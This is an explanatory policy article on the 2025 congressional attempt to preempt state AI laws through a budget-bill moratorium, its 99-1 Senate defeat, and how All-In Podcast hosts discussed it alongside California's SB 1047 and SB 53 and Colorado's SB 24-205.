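# The All-In Podcast and the 2025 fight over a federal moratorium on state AI laws

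## The moratorium and its defeat in the Senate, May to July 2025

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own artificial intelligence (AI) laws for ten years. Supporters wanted this moratorium because they feared a "patchwork" of up to 50 differing sets of state AI rules. The Senate rewrote the clause in June, then removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

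One of those supporters was David Sacks, whom Trump chose in December 2024 to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) names Sacks and Michael Kratsios as the White House technology advisers who backed the measure. Sacks, who co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, was also a host of the All-In Podcast, a weekly talk show on technology, markets and politics. He started it in 2020 with three friends who are also technology investors: Jason Calacanis, who backs start-ups at their earliest stage; Chamath Palihapitiya, who founded Social Capital; and David Friedberg, who founded The Production Board. Sacks kept appearing on the show after he took up the White House post, and the hosts discussed the moratorium while Congress was still debating it.

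### Preemption by way of the budget

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state rules on most matters within its powers, and it often does so by writing a federal rule to replace them. The 2025 proposal would have temporarily blocked state AI laws without setting a federal rule in their place, even though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the public that the bill was "creating a single national standard for AI".

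A budget reconciliation bill offered supporters an easier vote because it can pass the Senate by simple majority. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, explains in an analysis hostile to the proposal, *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage*, that the Byrd rule bars reconciliation provisions that have no effect on the budget or whose effect is merely incidental to another policy aim. The Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on what complies. A ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends money, and Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) warned within days of the clause's appearance that it might break Senate rules.

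### The House text

The moratorium first appeared in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) of 11 May, inside a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, but it did not depend on that money. For ten years from enactment, it would have barred state and local governments from enforcing existing or future laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems".

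The committee defined the third term, "automated decision system", broadly. It covered any computational process, whether derived from AI, statistical modelling or data analytics, that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That would include many credit scoring systems and software that ranks job applicants.

The exceptions mostly covered laws that helped AI or did not single it out. States could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it. They could also apply general laws that treated AI the same as other systems doing comparable work, and charge reasonable, cost-based fees on equal terms. A consumer-fraud statute would probably have survived, while a statute requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines would not. The committee also drafted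 the exceptions loosely, joining them with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to satisfy all of them. A later Senate draft turned the main ones into alternatives.

House Republicans made two changes before the floor vote. The bill sent to the Senate, as published by the U.S. Congress, covers state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that has "entered into interstate commerce", and it exempts any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. The bill passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI*, reported for the Associated Press that the moratorium had surprised those who follow the technology industry and outraged state governments.

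### The broadband condition

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had to give the moratorium a budgetary effect or lose it. On 5 June the committee published his version, which replaced the order to the states with a financial incentive. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) describes an offer of $500 million for AI infrastructure, open only to jurisdictions that paused their AI rules. The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress set up in 2021 to extend internet service. Later in June, Cruz's committee renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" (Axios, 2025).

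The main technical dispute then became what a state would lose by keeping its laws. Cruz said it would lose very little. His committee insisted, in a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, that the pause was "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states" and bound only those that took some of the new money. The bill reserved $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating bulk purchasing agreements. BEAD serves 56 states and territories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025), so an even split of the rest would have come to about $8.5 million each.

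But BEAD already had $42.45 billion, about 85 times the new $500 million, and the late-June draft put that older money at risk too. In *The AI Moratorium*, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI read the draft as making only new grants depend on compliance at the outset. But a separate clause let the Commerce Department take back grant funds from any state that broke the pause, and it did not limit this power to the new funds. A state could accept a few million dollars, enforce a law that a federal official later classed as AI regulation, and lose its whole broadband allocation. Even a state that refused the new money would have to accept the pause to recover its old grants if the department withdrew them for another reason, such as poor performance. Bullock and Arnold also thought that companies could probably sue to block a state law, since courts had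 read similar wording in airline legislation that way. The Center for American Progress argued that every state would have to certify compliance in its regular BEAD reports, whether or not it took any of the new money.

The parliamentarian had approved this draft, but on 26 June news broke that she had advised Cruz to rewrite it. The 27 June version tied the condition much more closely to the new fund, and even the Center for American Progress conceded that it dealt with nearly every problem the think tank had raised. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed, and Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that she and Cruz were still arguing over the $42.45 billion on 30 June. Cruz seems to have been right about states that stayed out, but those that joined were still at risk. His wording from that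 weekend let the department take back "grant funds" from any that broke the pause, without limiting this to the new money.

### Supporters and opponents

The case for the moratorium rested on the cost of complying with many laws at once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine "how to comply with 50 different sets of regulation". Business groups argued that small firms cannot afford the lawyers that large ones can. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, compiled by Cruz's side of the committee, includes this argument from the US Chamber of Commerce. It also quotes the American Innovators Network, a start-up lobby, which calls a patchwork of laws "a complete barrier to entry". Manufacturers, retailers and the conservative Club for Growth also supported the moratorium. Large companies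 backed it too, and Bloomberg Government reported that it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

The other main argument was that state rules would slow American companies in a race with China that the country had to win. Some supporters added that a pause would give lawmakers more time. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted consistent, evidence-based AI regulation and thought Congress was more likely to produce it if the states held off.

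Opponents doubted that Congress would use the moratorium to legislate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass an online privacy law or either of two bills on AI imitations of artists, the NO FAKES Act and the COPIED Act, while the states had acted. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the ban would have stopped states from protecting residents "while offering nothing in return at the federal level". The supporters' case was weakest here, because they spoke of a coming national framework but their text neither contained one nor obliged Congress to write one. Companies content with no rules would also have had little reason to ask Congress for a framework.

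The harms opponents feared were mostly to children and performers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the Nashville music industry championed, restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide and has sued its maker, wrote to lawmakers that a moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". Others worried about jobs or about deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos that impersonate real people. Many Republicans objected first on grounds of states' rights. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led 17 Republican governors in a letter against the provision.

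Forty state attorneys general and organisations as far apart politically as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress also opposed the moratorium, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that more than 260 state lawmakers opposed it in a letter. The Markup, an investigative news site, also named the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals as opponents.

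Estimates of how many state AI laws and proposals were at stake vary. The Markup cited Stanford researchers who had counted 131 AI regulations in 43 states since 2016, and it reported that the moratorium could affect 20 California laws in force and 30 more proposals. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, which takes a libertarian position friendlier to the moratorium, counted nearly 100 laws in force and nearly 1,000 pending.

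### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

On Sunday 29 June Cruz and Blackburn announced a compromise. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It also let states keep enforcing certain kinds of general law, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. These laws, however, had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it.

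Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium*, a second commentary published that same night, that this phrase undid the exemptions. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate nearly by design. Arnold and Bullock did not think the phrase qualified only the last item in the list, the common law, partly because of a comma and partly because the common law is too general to single out AI. On their reading, the moratorium would probably have blocked the ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn most wanted to save. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took the opposite view, that the new list merely gave examples of general laws the moratorium already spared. I think Arnold and Bullock have the stronger reading of the text, because the exemption depends on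 a test that the ELVIS Act, its most obvious beneficiary, would struggle to pass.

By Monday a coalition of more than 130 organisations was attacking the burden test, and Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. Axios (2025) calculated that four Republican votes would be enough to pass the amendment if every Democrat supported it. That evening Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell in a new amendment to remove it.

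### The vote of 1 July

The Senate took up the moratorium after four in the morning, during an all-night session of votes on amendments. Cruz spoke first and gave an angry speech (Congressional Record, 2025). He told senators that Trump had called the compromise terrific, that it "would have passed easily", and that the other side had backed out. He blamed China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical leftwing groups", but did not mention the Republican governors. He then withdrew the compromise, amendment No. 2602, and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's motion by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. He said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn still asked for a roll call.

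Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment had one operative line: "Strike section 40012." That section was the broadband version of the moratorium, which still had a ten-year term. The Markup reported that the Senate had already cut the term to five years, but the five-year text existed only in the amendment that Cruz had just withdrawn. The usual description, "ten-year ban", gives the correct length, but senators struck a condition on a $500 million fund, which bound states that chose to take the money. The Senate never voted separately on the flat prohibition that the House had passed.

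The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with Cruz in the majority. The only vote against came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider bill and had just announced his retirement. Later that day the Senate passed the bill without the provision by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the House approved the Senate's version by 218 to 214 on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

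Not all 99 senators who voted against the moratorium opposed preemption. A few hours earlier Cruz had believed he had a majority for a five-year pause. No vote tested this, but even Steyer thought the moratorium "might have survived". Blackburn's departure ended the compromise and probably left too few votes to defend the harsher underlying text. Supporters who stood by section 40012 would have gone on record against child-safety groups and their own governors, for a provision they expected to lose. They would also have put the larger bill at some risk, since it had no votes to spare and the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, reported that the AI clause had been a major sticking point for some conservatives. The Markup credited the defeat to a handful of Republican dissenters and a united Democratic party, which is a much better measure of the opposition than the final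 tally.

The leading opponents also did not reject preemption as such. Blackburn said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" of its own on children's safety and privacy. After the vote, Cantwell spoke of working towards a new federal framework for AI. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House committee where the moratorium began, promised to keep trying to preempt state laws.

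## What the All-In hosts said about the moratorium, May to July 2025

While the House bill waited in the Senate, the All-In hosts argued about who wanted AI regulated and why. Their episode of 31 May 2025, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, opened with a warning from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Amodei had told Axios that week that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Sacks recalled the claim as half of white-collar jobs within two years, and said nobody could know this so precisely. He accepted that AI carried real risks, including some chance of a superintelligence beyond human control, but thought Anthropic was exaggerating them for political ends.

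### Sacks on Anthropic and China

Sacks described "a very tightly wound network" of Anthropic, former Biden officials and effective altruists. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. His evidence was mostly connections between people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds Open Philanthropy, which has paid for much of the work on AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who according to Sacks handed out that money, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic. Two of Biden's AI officials, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, had gone to work at Anthropic.

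Sacks said this network's aim was "global compute governance", meaning national and then international control over the chips and data centres that AI needs. He saw the same aim in Biden's executive order on AI and "diffusion rule", a licensing system for selling advanced chips abroad.

The personal ties were real, and one was closer than Sacks suggested, because Karnofsky had already left Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic. But people who share friends and opinions can support the same policy without a common plan, and Sacks offered no evidence of one. His immediate quarrel was about chip exports. He wanted to sell chips to the Gulf states, and he complained that the former officials who opposed this were posing as China hawks to win over Republicans. The charge of a common plan also has little bearing on state laws, since someone who wants international control of computing has no particular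 reason to want 50 legislatures writing their own rules.

Sacks also distrusted regulation because he thought the greatest dystopian danger of AI was that governments would use it to control their citizens. He thought the United States had been heading that way until Trump's election and could easily do so again. This worry is awkward for a supporter of federal preemption, since a single federal standard would put the power he feared in one place and pass it to whoever won the next presidential election.

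His argument about China mattered more to the moratorium because its supporters in Congress also used it. Sacks said that strict safety rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. He put the risk of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30 per cent and the risk of AI escaping human control at "probably a much lower percentage", but did not say how he reached either estimate. When Friedberg and Calacanis pressed him on what winning meant, Sacks talked about market share. He said America would have won if its technology held 80 to 90 per cent of the world market, and would be "in big trouble" if China held 80 per cent. He also had military power in mind. Still, his comparison of the two risks leaves out how bad each outcome would be. A country can recover from losing a market but might not recover from losing control of a superintelligence, so the less likely event could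 deserve more of a government's attention.

Friedberg called the idea of an AI race between nations "a false narrative" and asked who had won the industrial revolution. Factories spread everywhere, he said, and most countries grew richer, as he expected them to with AI. Sacks agreed that the race had no finish line but compared it to an arms race, in which neither side can risk the other gaining a decisive lead. He thought even six months could matter because the technology was changing so fast. Friedberg replied that nuclear weapons only destroy, whereas AI lets people make more with less. Neither persuaded the other, but five weeks later Friedberg argued for federal preemption as strongly as anyone on the show, without mentioning China.

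Palihapitiya focused more on Anthropic's finances. He said its safety warnings tended to coincide with "key fundraising moments". Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their existing profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to keep attracting investors, and he thought alarming predictions were a clever way to do it. He named no dates or funding rounds, and suggested that listeners could check the pattern by asking a chatbot. Anthropic was raising money so often in those years that almost anything it announced would have fallen near a round. A financial motive would be a reason to check a warning, but would not make it false. Even Sacks did not fully agree with Palihapitiya. He said of the people who warn about existential risk, "I think they believe it all the time", though he allowed that they might time their press releases.

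None of the four mentioned the moratorium or state AI laws in that episode, although the show notes link to a Semafor article about Anthropic's opposition to Trump's bill. Sacks brought up the Byrd rule, which threatened the moratorium, but only to explain why the bill left out spending cuts proposed by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency.

### Amodei's alternative

Amodei set out his position in the New York Times on 5 June, the day Cruz's committee published its version of the moratorium. He wrote that he understood the worry about inconsistent state laws and competition with China, but he called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that he thought could change the world within two years. He argued that if Congress blocked the states without a plan of its own, the country would have neither state rules nor a national policy.

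Amodei proposed a federal transparency rule instead of the moratorium. Companies building the most powerful models would have to publish their policies for testing them and for reducing serious risks, including risks to national security, and say before each release what they had done to make the model safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies voluntarily. Amodei wanted a law partly because companies might stop doing so as their models grew more powerful and commercial pressure increased. He wrote that the rule could supersede state laws once Congress had passed it.

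This makes Sacks's portrayal of Anthropic harder to defend. Amodei was asking for disclosure, not chip licensing or an international body, and he was willing to let federal law displace state law. He and the hosts disagreed mainly about whether Congress should write a federal rule before preempting state laws, as Amodei wanted, or block the states immediately and leave the rule for later, as the moratorium would have done. His proposal would also have suited Anthropic, which already did most of what it would have required. Its largest competitors did too, so the rule would have given Anthropic little advantage over them.

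### Sacks in June

In All-In's 13 June episode, *ICE Raids, LA Riots, Strong Economic Data, Politicized Fed*, Sacks defended the budget bill without mentioning its AI moratorium. He called the bill a rare chance to pass Trump's campaign promises with 50 votes, and listed tax cuts, border security, untaxed tips, oil drilling and missile defence. He said a provision needed only "a nexus to a budgetary issue". Cruz had given the moratorium one the week before by tying it to broadband money.

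Sacks took a different approach to cryptocurrency, the other half of his White House brief. On 21 June, in All-In's *IPOs and SPACs are Back, Mag 7 Showdown, Zuck on Tilt*, he celebrated the Senate's passage of the GENIUS Act with 68 votes, 18 of them from Democrats. The act regulates stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Sacks said that crypto companies had asked for regulation so they would know what the rules were, and that sponsors had won over the banks by forbidding issuers to pay interest to token holders. He disliked that concession but thought such compromises were necessary to pass a law. The act set a federal standard and went through the Senate by the ordinary 60-vote route. The supporters of the AI moratorium had no comparable standard to offer Democrats.

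A week later, on 28 June, Sacks discussed AI and copyright in the last segment of the All-In episode *12 Day War, Socialism Wins in NYC, Stocks All-Time High, AI Copyright*. He welcomed a court ruling that Anthropic could train its models on books it had lawfully bought, and said that if American companies could not train freely on copyrighted work, "we will lose the AI race to China". Calacanis, who had licensed his own book to Microsoft, wanted AI companies to share their revenue with publishers and authors. The discussion concerned federal copyright law, and no one brought up the states. In the next episode, on 4 July, Calacanis said Sacks had talked about AI regulation "the last time", and may have been referring to this discussion.

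### The 4 July episode

The hosts recorded the episode *Big Beautiful Bill, Elon/Trump, Dollar Down Big, Harvard’s Money Problems, Figma IPO* after the Senate struck the moratorium and before the House approved the final bill. Sacks was absent. Calacanis asked the other two hosts whether states should have a say in how companies deploy AI within their borders or the federal government should take over, and for how long. He said he had suggested that ten years was a little too long.

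Friedberg said he generally wanted states to govern themselves but made an exception for AI because companies sell it across state and national borders. If each state made its own rules about how to develop models or what software a company could deploy, he said, it would be "practically impossible" for companies like Google or OpenAI to serve customers across the country, and consumers and the job market would suffer. He also doubted that state regulators understood the technology well enough to write good rules so early. Of everything dropped from the bill, he was most disappointed to lose preemption, which he had put at the top of his list for the American economy.

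National companies already operate under state-by-state rules on privacy, insurance and product safety, and many follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so "practically impossible" is too strong. The Constitution does not generally forbid state rules that affect business in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

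Friedberg's argument is stronger for rules about developing models. A company can show a notice to chatbot users in Utah and not in Texas, but it cannot easily train a different version of a model for each state, because training is the most expensive step and the company does it once for all its customers. A strict training rule in California would therefore become the rule for everyone, including people who have no vote there. This is a good argument for a national law on model development, but a much weaker one for the moratorium that the House passed, which also covered state laws on how landlords, employers and other businesses used AI. The clause would only have stopped the states from regulating, though Friedberg spoke as if it would have forced regulation up to the federal level.

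Palihapitiya based his case on national security. He rejected Calacanis's comparison of AI to abortion, which the Supreme Court returned to the states in 2022. Palihapitiya said abortion concerned an individual woman, who could choose which state to go to. He called AI the basis of American technological and economic supremacy, and said states should no more legislate on it than have "competitive armies".

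States don't need competing armies because the federal government has one. But in July 2025 the federal government had no general AI law, and the moratorium would not have created one. Much of what states had passed also had little to do with national defence, as Palihapitiya acknowledged when he discussed why the moratorium was defeated. He called the states' concerns about child safety, and Tennessee's about musicians' rights, "legitimate things that need to get ironed out", and thought Congress could have dealt with them in a federal framework. Blackburn had said much the same when she abandoned her deal with Cruz, but she wanted the federal protections in place before the states lost theirs.

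He also argued that fifty sets of regulation, along with the "pet organizations" he expected to spring up around them, would hurt competition. They would slow down startups that lacked the money to comply or fight, and so favour a handful of incumbents. This makes some sense, because a small company pays nearly as much as a large one to read and follow a law. A legislature can reduce the problem by exempting small firms, as California's lawmakers tried to do in the bill that Friedberg criticised. But if a patchwork protects incumbents, it is odd that Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority. They may have disliked the cost of complying more than they valued the protection, or they may have expected to do better with no state rules at all. Either way, large companies stood to gain from the moratorium as well as startups.

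### Calacanis's counterexamples

Calacanis presented most of the states' case, though he said he was describing other people's position, not his own. He pointed out that Americans already live with a patchwork of state laws on online gambling, cannabis and psychedelics, and said a federal rule might follow once the states had tried things out. Palihapitiya asked why he kept grouping AI with matters of individual rights. Calacanis answered that people might well see AI that way because it would directly affect their work and their lives, and that AI was hard to assign to one level of government because it "is going to affect everything".

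Palihapitiya then brought up the Food and Drug Administration. He said that taking drugs is an individual matter too, yet states cannot bypass the federal approval system. Cannabis fits that argument poorly, as Calacanis noticed, because it remains illegal under federal law but the federal government has largely let states set their own policies. Calacanis also suggested that internet law had developed from the states upwards, but the example he cited, Section 230, is a federal statute that overrides conflicting state law. Congress passed it in 1996, when the commercial web was only a few years old, to shield websites from liability for most of what their users post. Calacanis half conceded the point by asking what would have happened if AOL and GeoCities had faced different rules in every state.

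He had a stronger example in self-driving cars. Waymo's cars were already driving in Palo Alto, and several companies were operating in Austin. He asked whether a city or state should have a say in that. Palihapitiya said he did not know the details well enough, but that the subject seemed to touch "both the states and the federal". He objected to cities regulating the underlying technology, saying, "I don't think a city has any idea how to regulate a model." Calacanis agreed at once.

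That brief exchange produced a better division of labour than the moratorium did, with Congress regulating the models and states keeping some authority over how people use them on local roads. Friedberg's strongest point about model development fits this division. The House text did not separate the two. Because it covered AI systems as well as models, it could have blocked some of the driverless-car rules that Palihapitiya was prepared to leave partly to the states.

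### The threshold in SB 1047

Friedberg cited a California bill as an example of naive state regulation. He said the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom had declined to sign, used "model parameters" to decide which models would go through a regulatory review. He was referring to SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. It was meant to prevent catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons or attacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

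Friedberg had the threshold wrong. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, regardless of how many parameters (adjustable numbers) they had. It would also have covered companies that adapted one of these models using at least 3 × 10^25 further operations at a cost of more than $10 million. "Regulatory review" is also misleading, because the final bill did not require any official's approval before release. Developers would have sent a statement of compliance to the attorney general, who could have sued them.

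Parameters and computation are related, but they measure different things. For the usual kind of language model, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of training operations, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, close to the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly a third of the SB 1047 threshold. With three times as much data, the same model would cross it without gaining a single parameter.

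Part of Friedberg's complaint still holds after the correction. Computation is a rough guide to danger, and a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from each operation. The drafters expected this and let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million floor would have stayed, adjusted for inflation. Friedberg also objected that regulators were thinking only of language models and had forgotten the models that control robots and cars. The definition was not limited to language models, though most robotics models were far too small and cheap to meet it.

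Newsom also criticised the threshold in his veto message, but for nearly the opposite reason. He worried that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that a law aimed only at the largest would give the public false confidence. Biden's 2023 executive order had used the same crude threshold, 10^26 operations, to decide which companies had to report to the federal government, so moving regulation to Washington would not in itself have produced a better measure.

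### Counting state AI laws

Friedberg said states had passed about 70 AI laws and proposed over a thousand, "if the numbers are right". Calacanis had just given the same figure for proposals, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which tracks bills for state lawmakers. When the hosts discussed the subject again in October, Sacks put the number of laws passed at 118.

The figure of a thousand is accurate for bills filed in 2025, most of which were never going to become law. Seventy looks low for all the laws passed to date, since the NCSL reported that 38 states had adopted or enacted around 100 measures in 2025 alone, and Stanford had counted 131 since 2016. The laws governors signed over the summer explain some of the gap between Friedberg's figure and Sacks's, but the totals also depend on the period covered and on what counts as an AI law.

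The NCSL's definition is broad. "Adopted or enacted" covers resolutions, which are usually not binding, as well as statutes. The NCSL's 2025 list includes a North Dakota law against using a robot to stalk or harass someone, which puts no burden on a company training a language model. It also includes Montana's "right to compute" law, which limits the state's power to restrict computing and is closer to what the hosts wanted than to the laws they feared.

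Friedberg's argument depends on how many state laws governed the development of models, and in July 2025 there were few. California had passed a law requiring developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and Colorado had placed duties on developers of systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Neither law had taken effect. No state had yet enacted a safety law for frontier models, the most capable kind. California enacted the first, SB 53, that September.

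## The hosts' case against the California and Colorado laws, July to October 2025

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, the All-In Podcast and Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors, co-hosted the Washington event at which Trump presented his AI Action Plan. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, reported that Sacks had produced the plan with Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, and went through it on stage with his fellow hosts. In his speech, Trump thanked Sacks for organising the summit and greeted the other three hosts by name (transcript in Roll Call, *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders*, 2025).

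Trump told the audience that the country needed "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating this industry" (Michigan Public, 2025). His plan was more modest and relied on federal funding, since a president cannot override state laws by publishing a plan. Under the plan, agencies were to "consider a state’s AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions" (Fortune, 2025) and limit funding where a state's rules might make it less effective.

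The plan also said that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. The plan did not explain how an agency should tell a prudent law from a burdensome one. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told CFO Dive that "a whole slew of funding" might be at risk because the wording was so broad. Cruz had put similar pressure on states through broadband grants, but he had named the specific fund.

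### The October episode

The hosts returned to state laws in the episode *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, released on 3 October 2025. Four days earlier, Newsom had signed SB 53, the narrower successor to the bill he vetoed in 2024. The hosts also attacked Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending.

All four hosts disliked both laws, but they disagreed on the remedy. Palihapitiya called for "a complete moratorium" while the federal government worked out a framework. Friedberg wanted Congress to pass a law setting standards for AI and specifying what states could and could not do. Sacks, back on the show for this discussion, called the July moratorium well intentioned but now argued for a single federal standard. Nobody said what that standard should require, so it was hard to judge whether it would be better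 than the state laws.

### SB 53 and the "trap for startups"

Sacks said that SB 53 would be "a bunch of red tape" but not so bad if it were the only law of its kind. He objected to having 50 such laws, each with its own reporting rules, deadlines and officials to report to. He said this would be "a trap for startups" and perhaps worse than Europe, where the EU had at least tried to create one authority.

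SB 53 applies to very few companies. Its text, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the vetoed bill. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it counts as a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

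Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model that lists details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

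Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. At each release they must summarise their risk assessments, and they must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of these publishing and reporting rules, but only from large developers.

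Calacanis said of SB 53, "You gotta go to the government to release a new model", and compared the process to Apple's App Store. This is wrong. A developer posts its report on its own website before or when it releases a model, and no official has to approve the model. Sacks then described the law as a reporting requirement but did not correct him.

The hosts also complained that nobody knew what "safety" meant. SB 53 is fairly specific, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or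 user. Friedberg compared the law to making every factory report on its risk of a nuclear explosion, even if it handled no nuclear material. The law's computing threshold excludes nearly all AI developers, though a large developer above it must look for these dangers even if its model turns out to have none.

A startup with 20 employees that builds a product on a model it pays OpenAI or Anthropic to use has no obligations under SB 53, because it has not trained a frontier model. If it downloads and adapts an open model, it probably still has none, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. This would be true even if all fifty states passed exact copies of SB 53. Only a startup that trained its own model above the threshold would have to publish the short release report and report incidents, and it would still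 not need the framework.

Sacks's trap depends on other states setting lower thresholds or regulating something else, which could well happen. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might become dangerous too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Sacks called the law "the camel's nose under the tent" and said that its author, Scott Wiener, and his allies had 17 more AI bills. He was right to expect more laws. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reported in mid-October that the state had enacted more than a dozen, including SB 53. Newsom had also presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

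If other states copied SB 53 with small changes, the largest developers would have to track different definitions and deadlines, but they have the resources to do so, and one published framework could satisfy many states at once. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services allow developers to meet the act's incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal requirement that is at least as strict. The act stops California's cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which addresses the local patchwork that Palihapitiya had complained about in July.

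### Colorado's law and the mortgage example

Sacks criticized Colorado's law most strongly. He asked listeners to imagine a mortgage officer using an AI model to review applications. The form does not mention race, and the officer relies on neutral criteria such as credit ratings and financial holdings. If a protected group still does worse, Sacks said, the decisions could count as discriminatory, and the developer could be liable even though its model gave a truthful answer. He could see no way for developers to comply except by building "a new DEI layer" into their models to promote diversity, equity and inclusion, which he called the return of "woke AI".

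Mortgage decisions do fall under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which covers any "high-risk" system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about lending, employment, housing, insurance, health care, education, legal services or essential government services. But the act exempts systems developed or approved by a body that the Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises, such as Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, whose underwriting software many lenders use. A bank also complies automatically if its regulator examines it under AI rules at least as strict as Colorado's.

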